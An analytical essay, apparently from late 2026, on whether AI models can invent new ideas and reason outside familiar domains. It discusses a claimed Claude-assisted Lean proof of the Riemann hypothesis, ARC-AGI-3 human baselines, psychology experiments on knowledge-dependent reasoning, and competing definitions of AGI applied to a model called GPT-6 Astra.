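On 20 November, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. After several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis.

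Alpöge also posted a four-page note, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The argument derives from a known method that Stepanov used to prove an analogous statement for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity. If we can build such a polynomial that vanishes five times at every point we want to count, there are at most 100 / 5 = 20 of those points.

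Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so the method did not carry over to the original hypothesis. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes 100 times as long, the proof needs a chain about ten times as long.

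Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known, but using a growing chain of lifts in place of multiplicity seems to have been new. If the note is right about where the idea came from, the chain of lifts is the best candidate among these proofs for a new concept from a model. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct but not who came up with the idea, so the credit to Claude rests on an Anthropic employee's account.

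Alpöge contributed a good deal too. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made its crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's note gives a shorter timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. Claude's August attempt had failed, and we don't know whether the later success was due to a better model, Alpöge's guidance or both.

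Mathematicians have commented on both the proof's new ideas and its reliance on earlier work. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", and Torres reports that two number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, have discussed what those ideas could make possible. Filippo Nuccio emphasised that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao wrote that his first impression was that it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. These judgements are compatible, since a proof can rely on decades of earlier work and still contain a new idea.

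They are also provisional, because nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of it. He tried to produce a written version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). He expects that the argument can be greatly simplified. The proof will look much more like an invention if mathematicians reduce it to a few hundred pages built around the chain of lifts than if it remains an enormous assembly of known techniques.

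A written proof from a model may not settle such questions either. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written version. A reader who traces the ideas through the written version could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how the checked proof works.

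### An answer that experts did not expect

A model trained on mathematicians' writing also picks up their opinions about open problems, and these can be wrong. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier reports OpenAI's claim that an AI-generated proof puts it at exactly 9/4. At that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 for an exponent of 2.

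OpenAI published the faster method in October and, in November, the proof that no method can do better. The proof is harder to explain as a product of stored knowledge, because many of the field's experts had expected the opposite. But mathematicians had long ago defined the exponent and made it an important question, and the model could draw on decades of their work.

### The invention gap

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". In the same report, they expected AI to produce new scientific knowledge over the next one to two years in fields where models had strong domain knowledge. They cited work by Hsu in quantum physics, in which one part of an AI system proposed results and another checked them.

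According to Faisal, ARC Prize said in December that models had shown in 2026 that they could exhaustively work through open problems once people had formalised them. It gave OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Alpöge's Riemann proof as examples, and said both used the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: working out goals, planning, memory and exploration. It said models still could not create genuinely new ideas, a limitation it calls the invention gap.

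The 2026 proofs don't strictly refute the January statement, because nobody has shown that models found them efficiently, and it is too early to say whether the Riemann proof will change how mathematicians work. But "science fiction" now looks overconfident, since it suggests something remote. In January, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis could reasonably have been named as a problem that required invention, because mathematicians thought it would take new concepts. Nine months later, a model had proved it without new concepts. If we decide that a problem never needed invention whenever a model solves it, no proof could ever show that models can invent.

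The phrase "once formalised" may also understate what the models did. People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, but Alpöge's archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used along the way). Many must restate known mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Others are presumably new, and someone or something had to decide they were worth stating, because Lean can check whether a lemma is true but not whether it will help.

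ARC Prize has a point about where the problems came from. Buckmaster called the September results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess match in which a computer beat the world champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, but mathematicians also decide which objects to define and which questions to ask. Riemann's great contribution here was a conjecture he never proved. If a model proposed a conjecture that occupied mathematicians for the next century, that would be much better evidence of invention than another proof of an old one.

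ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test for this gap. Faisal describes tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones, and Case and Danger call it a test of open-ended innovation. It will be hard to score. If the designers check for a specific idea, that idea is new only to the model. If they accept any good idea, they need a way to recognise one they have never thought of. An automatic score would solve that problem, but it would also let companies generate practice tasks, as they can for grid puzzles and games.

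A test could measure how useful an invented concept is. The system would define a new operation after seeing some tasks, and the designers would measure how much the operation shortens solutions to tasks the system has not seen. This would reward useful concepts without requiring the designers to think of them first. It would not cover ideas whose value takes years to become clear.

### Choosing what to investigate

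Research also involves judgements that no program can check in advance, such as whether an experiment is worth running. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), tests such judgements on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model or human expert designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill should matter much less than choosing what to try.

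Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task, which is a more demanding standard than a typical expert's attempt. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computation. For example, if the best expert attempt took 230 hours of computing time to reach a result, the model would need about 100.

The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or increased roughly tenfold over the ten months to October. This implies that the best models were only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts at the start. The amount of published AI research can't have grown nearly as much in that time, so knowing more of it is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Better reasoning or training on similar research tasks could explain it.

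Practice is a serious possibility because researchers publish a huge number of AI papers and a great deal of code, and AI companies have private records of their own experiments, including the failures that rarely appear in papers. Many experiments also produce a number, such as a model's error rate, so developers can reward a model for choices that turned out well even though no program could have judged them beforehand. *TasteVal* is therefore good evidence that models can choose what to investigate in a field they know, but it doesn't test whether they could do so in an unfamiliar one. The designers also set the eight tasks, so the models chose only how to pursue the questions they were given.

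In one small example from mathematics, AI models helped people judge a proof without a formal checker. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Because the draft was new and written in ordinary mathematical prose, there was no published criticism for the models to reproduce, and they could not simply run it through Lean. However, their training had covered a lot of number theory.

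## Does human reasoning depend on knowledge too?

People rely on domain knowledge too. Those who worked on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, knew a great deal of number theory. But part of the case against calling models generally intelligent is that people depend on knowledge differently. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that human reasoning is "not similarly bound to knowledge", which allows that people need knowledge, as long as they need it less than models do. The ARC-AGI-3 paper from ARC Prize Foundation leaves out "similarly", which makes the claim much stronger.

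"Bound" is also ambiguous. If it means that people can't reason at all without domain knowledge, the foundation is clearly right to deny it, but the denial is much harder to defend if "bound" means that people reason much better with such knowledge.

### The case for the premise

People with no preparation can finish games that nobody outside the foundation had seen. The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco without telling them the rules or goals, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

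Specialist backgrounds didn't seem to help with grid puzzles either. *ARC AGI 2* describes tests of 407 people who reported their occupation and their experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. None of these factors had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. If the puzzles required the methods of a particular field, people from that field should have done better. However, this comparison can't detect the effect of knowledge that all the participants shared, such as familiarity with pictures, screens and falling objects, which may have been essential to solving the puzzles.

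Young children also investigate things they know little about. In an experiment by Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz, preschoolers learned that only some beads switched on a machine, then received two beads joined together. Many sensibly pulled the beads apart and tried each one separately, though nobody had taught them to.

The best argument that people can reason without domain knowledge may come from history. People created every field's knowledge, so at some point they must have reasoned without it. But they did this over thousands of years, mostly by building on what others had found. This history is therefore better evidence of what humanity can do without domain knowledge than of what one person can do in a few hours.

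### A video game in disguise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much existing knowledge helps people play a new game. Their game had platforms, ladders, spikes and an angry pink creature. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door, but the instructions didn't mention this. The researchers then made versions that stopped players from using particular kinds of knowledge but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

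| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
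| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the average leaves out those who quit, it understates how hard this version was.

The disguises might have slowed people down just by making the screen harder to see. To test this, the researchers used a program that learned by trial and error and started with no knowledge of objects. They ran it on similarly disguised versions of a smaller game. It did about equally well on most versions, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. This suggests that most of the human slowdown came from lost knowledge, although the same screens may not be equally hard for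 a program and a person to read. The program needed about 4 million actions to finish the undisguised version of the smaller game, compared with about 3,000 for people.

Knowing that keys open doors is fairly specific to games and buildings. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did so when the key looked like a plain block. Players who could not use such knowledge took more than twice as long, but they could still work out the game. Hiding which things were objects slowed players down more, and knowing what is an object is very general knowledge. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have a primitive notion of objects at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months.

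The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that people reason equally well without knowledge, but it fits a narrower claim that they depend less on knowledge of a particular field than on Core Knowledge priors. The foundation doesn't count those priors as domain knowledge, so its contrast between people and models depends partly on that definition.

Knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

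### Familiar ideas in the ARC games

Although ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, people still found some. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 completed games (25.7%), players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. Models with specialised harnesses did so in 21.8% of their successful runs. One person took an object for a Mario-style teleport pipe, but dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire.

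Players also guessed some rules before seeing them in action. They did this for 4.0% of the rules that the researchers could time, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the models. One player identified a green endpoint as the goal before reaching it. The designers had excluded conventions such as green for "go", but we can't tell whether the colour or something else prompted the guess.

ARC Prize lists mistaking a new game for a familiar one as a common failure of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Mario example shows that people make the same kind of mistake, so perhaps people are only better than models at abandoning a bad analogy. We can't tell from the recordings, because they include only people who finished. In these successful runs, people corrected 11 of 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and models corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in both cases. People also don't say everything they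 think, so they probably had more wrong ideas and analogies than the recordings contain.

The two groups did explore differently. People had no particular hypothesis behind 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% for models. People also described rules roughly in half of their runs, compared with 14.3% for models, for example by saying that an enemy follows the player without working out its delay. This may mean that people rely less on a complete theory when they start a game, but models' ideas could also look more definite because models have to write them down.

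### The same logic with different content

If human reasoning didn't depend on knowledge, people should handle the same logical problem equally well whatever it was about. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of this. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

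The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3 instead, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. In another version, the cards represent people in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Far more people correctly choose the beer and the 16, although the logic is the same.

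In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on new versions of this problem. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice was right one time in six. Most people did no better than chance, even with realistic rules. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. A bonus for good performance made no significant difference. The models also did better with realistic rules and were generally more accurate than people.

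One objection is that the bar version may not require the same reasoning, because someone who knows how bars check ages can pick the right cards from memory. That would explain why the bar version is easier, but it would also mean that people often use knowledge to avoid abstract reasoning, which they find difficult.

Beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, because the same reasoning would prove that mice are flowers. But the conclusion is true, so the argument can seem sound. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In their own tests, both people and models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. On much simpler inferences, the content didn't significantly affect the accuracy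 of either people or models.

Some newer models show almost none of this bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments, some with nonsense words such as "blargs". On average, models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models but as high as 46.9 for weaker ones. So the best models can judge these arguments with little interference from belief, which many people find hard to do. But they may have learned the methods of formal logic from their training data, since the field is well documented.

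### Expertise and transfer

Chess provided an early example of how much expert thinking depends on familiar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. With randomly scattered pieces, the master's advantage disappeared. Later research found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.

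That experiment tested memory, and a player could reason well about a position without remembering it. A 2009 study by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet is more relevant because it tested problem-solving. They gave expert players problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't. On their own openings, players did about as well as people whose overall chess skill was one standard deviation higher. The experts could still play in unfamiliar openings, but they reasoned noticeably better about positions they knew.

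People also often fail to transfer skills to very different tasks. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one in ten people found this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who splits up an army and sends it to a fortress along several roads. About three in ten of them solved the problem, and about three-quarters did after a hint that the story was relevant, which suggests that many had the knowledge they needed but didn't think to use it.

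Training in one skill also seems to do little for unrelated abilities. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found that the benefits to those abilities were close to zero in the better-designed studies, which compared the training with another activity. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even undergraduates and academics in mathematics solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions of Wason's card task.

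ARC Prize Foundation says that people describe models as having "jagged intelligence" because their dependence on knowledge makes them excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Human experts are jagged too, since a great chess player may be an ordinary mathematician. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a chess player can also learn to drive or run a shop. When people fail to transfer a skill from one field to another, it shows that specialised skill is narrow, but they may still have a fairly general ability to learn.

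### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed, revising or leaving out the rest. The 100% figure therefore follows from the selection rule. It means that every game is solvable by some people, though nobody had to finish them all.

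Suppose each person has an independent 20% chance of finishing a game. The chance that at least two of ten people finish it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

So a game that four-fifths of people would fail still has a better-than-even chance of counting as solvable by humans.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. People completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. One game with a low success rate accounted for 54 of those plays, but weighting every game equally raises the average only to 45%. The average is probably lower for the private games, which are harder.

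These averages probably understate what people could do with more time or motivation. Testers had a 90-minute session, a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a $5 reward for each success, so they could earn more by moving on from a difficult game. The median unsuccessful attempt across all candidate games lasted only 5.9 minutes. The foundation removed sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, but some of the remaining failures could still come from people giving up early.

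People's average scores on the grid puzzles are higher, but also well below 100%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people online on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Test | Solved by at least one or two people | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 98.8% | 60.2% in two attempts, 64.2% in three |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%, by selection | 66% of test grids, or 75% averaged by puzzle |
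| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100%, by selection | 42% of plays |

Individual scores on ARC-AGI-1 varied widely around the average. On the evaluation puzzles, 33.8% of participants solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. About a quarter dropped out before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues estimate that the true average for three attempts lies between 55.9% and 68.9%. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize's website gives an average of 60% without making clear which puzzles it covers.

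The contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI is lopsided, because it gives people credit for a game if any two of ten succeed, while each model has to play every game itself. The forum user momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its selection rule and had a good reason to exclude games that might be impossible. A fairer comparison would still have favoured people in March 2026, but by November the best models were well above the average tester on all three tests.

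### Childhood, evolution and trillions of words

People may seem to need little knowledge to solve a new puzzle because they acquired the relevant knowledge long before. To compare people with models fairly, we have to count what a person learned in childhood and inherited through evolution, as well as what a model learned in training.

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much.

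Children also learn by seeing and acting, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this gives them a huge amount of data. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and the eyes send the brain two megabytes per second, the total is about 115 trillion bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text are about 60 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model. But most of what a child sees is nearly the same as a moment earlier, so much of this data adds little. Children born blind also learn to reason well, so people can't need all that visual data.

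Evolution supplies some of the rest. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store solutions to millions of puzzles, but it could be enough to build a brain that quickly learns about objects, space and other people. Selection shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and there is no obvious way to convert that process into an amount of training data.

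The evidence doesn't support a difference in kind between how people and models depend on knowledge when they reason. People reason worse when problems stop matching what they know, and models can solve some problems unlike those in their training. It is harder to say how much more models depend on knowledge, because few of the experiments that removed familiar knowledge from models also tested people. In one that did, disguising some of the easier language puzzles lowered people's scores about as much as it lowered reasoning models' scores. The difference between people and models may well be larger on harder tasks or in fields with little written material.

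People and models differ most clearly in how efficiently they acquire general knowledge. People develop broadly useful concepts from one childhood and a compact genetic inheritance, while models need far more text than anyone could read. Once they have that knowledge, the best models no longer seem to need more experience of each new task than people do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually needed fewer moves than ARC Prize's human baseline.

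## Does dependence on knowledge mean that models fall short of general intelligence?

In the April 2026 version of its ARC-AGI-3 paper, ARC Prize Foundation gave the models' "limited ability to cover novel domains" as a key argument that they fall short of AGI. If we add the definition of AGI from the same paper, the argument has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
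2. Large reasoning models reason well only in domains they know.
3. So they can cover few domains that are new to them.
4. So they are not generally intelligent.

Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, made this argument informally in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that companies had trained their models heavily for coding, so the models did badly when given something unfamiliar.

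Step 1 is a definition, so no test score can refute it. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about models, and the evidence for both weakened between April and December.

### Which steps still hold?

The word "only" makes step 2 too strong. GPT-5 could mostly follow the rules of chess in positions unlike any real game, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly all its test problems in obscure programming languages once it could use tools. A weaker version of step 2 is still true, namely that models reason much better about what they know. On CL-bench, which requires models to use unfamiliar documents, the scores Tencent reported in July were still below 25%.

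Step 3 follows from step 2 only if a model can't get the missing knowledge for itself. Suppose a factory asks a model to operate a machine that nobody has documented. The model will reason badly at first, but if it can try the controls and record what happens, it will soon have the knowledge it lacked. Dependence on knowledge therefore prevents a model from working in new domains only if the model is also slow to learn them. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn through this kind of experimentation on a small scale, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

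It is also unclear what counts as a domain. If every game is one, Astra covered 55 new domains in a single test. But the foundation treats all the games as one domain when its paper describes training on lookalike games as "domain-specific overfitting". By that count, models have added one domain since April, possibly with the help of practice. The same question applies to the open model that Frieder used for the 2026 competition, which learned new rules within a domain that its designers had prepared it for.

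The foundation also said that models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence", because people have to collect the data and build the programs that check answers. That claim has held up fairly well. Astra wrote its own program to check its predictions in one game, but the game supplied a reliable signal to check them against. Where no such signal exists, people still have to judge the work.

Step 4 requires a comparison with people, because the definition requires a model to learn only as efficiently as a human does. Few people could learn an unfamiliar profession in an afternoon, so slow learning counts against a model only where people learn faster. People no longer learn faster than models in these games, but they probably still do over months in a job.

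### Five definitions applied to one model

Whether a model counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on step 1. The table applies five definitions of general intelligence to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize and OpenAI each have their own. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, proposes another. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a lower standard. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence.

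| Definition | What a system must do | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | No, if "any" is literal |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | Probably not |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Do the mental tasks that people can typically do | Probably not yet |
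| Chen and colleagues | Have enough breadth and depth of ability | Yes |

ARC Prize's definition is extremely demanding if taken literally. A model without a body can't learn to ride a bicycle, so "any skill" presumably means any mental skill. The definition also doesn't specify whose learning speed is the standard. If it is that of the median learner of each skill, hardly any person would qualify. Someone with an even chance of matching the median on each of 20 unrelated skills would have a 0.5²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching it on all of them. The chance is higher in practice because people who learn one skill quickly tend to learn others quickly, but most people would still fail.

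ARC Prize also defines AGI more loosely, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. There is some evidence that Astra meets this definition, from its results on ARC-AGI-3 and from its average score at the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, which was above the median person's. But both results come from games, so they are little evidence of how efficiently it would learn a trade.

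The economic definition, by contrast, does not count dependence on knowledge against a model. An employer who needs accounts checked doesn't mind whether a model reasons its way through them or has seen millions of similar accounts. ARC Prize calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an "incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can give a model skill by using enough data. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* traces the disagreement to two founders of AI research. Marvin Minsky wanted to automate tasks that people already do, while John McCarthy wanted machines that could solve problems they had not been prepared for. Chollet prefers McCarthy's view.

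Step 1 follows McCarthy. On Minsky's view, dependence on knowledge matters only if it stops a model from doing the work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from real occupations, so it is unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's economic standard. Even a high score wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because doing well on separate, clearly described tasks is easier than doing a whole job.

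Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the branch of psychology that grew out of Cattell's and Horn's work. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and the ten include general knowledge and "on-the-spot reasoning", which is close to fluid intelligence. So knowledge raises a model's score, whereas in Chollet's formula it lowers the result. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Knowledge rose only from 8 points to 9, while on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7.

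Those scores are from 2025, and Astra would certainly do better, but its success at games would add little. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60% if nothing else changed. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and Astra also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless it has notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a workaround that can hide this weakness. They would presumably say the same of the software that condenses long conversations, which helped Astra reach 99.9%.

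The equal weights are a choice. Someone who thinks reasoning matters more than the speed of simple responses, another of the ten abilities, could give reasoning more weight. The total also doesn't show whether one severe weakness makes the other abilities less useful. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs, however well they reasoned, so the missing memory may matter more than ten points out of 100.

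Under Legg's standard, a Minimal AGI doesn't need exceptional achievements, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but it shouldn't fail at mental tasks that an ordinary person can do. Legg has suggested testing this in two stages. The system would first attempt a wide range of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task it couldn't do. If the team found none, we could treat the system as generally intelligent for practical purposes.

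No one has reported such a test of Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were still pointing out failures when a later version reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. These complaints don't show whether most people could have done the same tasks, but they make it doubtful that a determined team would search for two months and find nothing. Under this standard, dependence on knowledge would count against a model only if it caused failures on ordinary tasks, most of which involve familiar things.

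Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines as we judge people. We consider someone generally intelligent because they can do many kinds of things reasonably well, without asking how much practice they needed. Nobody is good at everything, so we shouldn't demand perfection or universal competence of a machine. Chen and colleagues point out that language models hold conversations well enough to pass versions of Turing's test, solve hard problems in mathematics and help with research. They reject the objection that models learn inefficiently, because someone who took longer to acquire an ability still has it, and because people start learning with the benefit of a long evolutionary history.

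This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that relying on training shows a lack of intelligence, but it sets a low bar for adapting to new things. Chen and colleagues made their case in February 2026, and a month later the best model scored 0.5% on games that ordinary members of the public could often finish. Anyone who accepts their definition has to say that the models of that time were still generally intelligent, and that their low scores reflect a gap in an otherwise broad range of abilities. This position is coherent, since people have gaps too, but it leaves out much of what Cattell meant by fluid ability.

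### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this as a claim that Astra is AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, as making a claim about history. On this reading, people may one day look back on Astra as the start of the AGI era, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era despite lacking most features of today's phones. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI" because it had not shown robust human-level ability across real life or in open-ended invention.

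ARC Prize had just measured Astra's 99.9% and called the model a "step-function change" in capabilities. But it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize gave two reasons:

- It had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".
- The games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike the real world.

That caveat does not appear in ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but it dates from before September. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk that spring that passing the test would not mean we have AGI, but that we could be very confident we don't have it while the test remained unsolved. According to The Decoder, Chollet already held in 2025 that solving the ARC tests was necessary for AGI but not the same as achieving it.

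So the foundation treats the games as a one-way test. This can be reasonable. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is generally intelligent. A generally intelligent model would pass the test 95% of the time, and other models would pass 60% of the time, perhaps because they had practised on similar games. Then:

- If the model fails, the chance that it is generally intelligent drops from 10% to about 1%.
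- If it passes, the chance rises from 10% to about 15%.

Failing the test is much stronger evidence against general intelligence than passing is for it, but passing is still some evidence. The foundation accepts this, since it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Anyone who cited the scores below 1% as strong evidence against AGI in March should have become more open to it by September.

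Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward. This is consistent with denying that Astra is AGI, because a model can fall short of AGI and still be evidence that we will reach it sooner.

The one-way argument also assumes that a model fails because it lacks intelligence. In July, OpenAI showed that GPT-5.6's low official score came partly from software that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Donkers was therefore somewhat too confident that an unsolved test rules out AGI.

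Donkers had also predicted, as a personal guess, that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would pass the test. He doubted that any success would be due to the transformer, the standard design for language models, and thought a solution might not even use backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks. OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, so we can't check directly whether it fits his prediction. However, Frieder's system scored over 75% with an open language model of a familiar kind, so existing methods evidently went much further than Donkers expected.

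Even in December, models had not fully passed the test by one of ARC Prize's standards. The foundation says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its Standard harness, where the best score was still Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. Faisal adds that nobody had claimed the $700,000 grand prize for open systems. Requiring a perfect score with the Standard harness seems too strict a condition for general intelligence, because the human testers averaged well below 81.2% even on the easier public games.

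### What a bounded game leaves out

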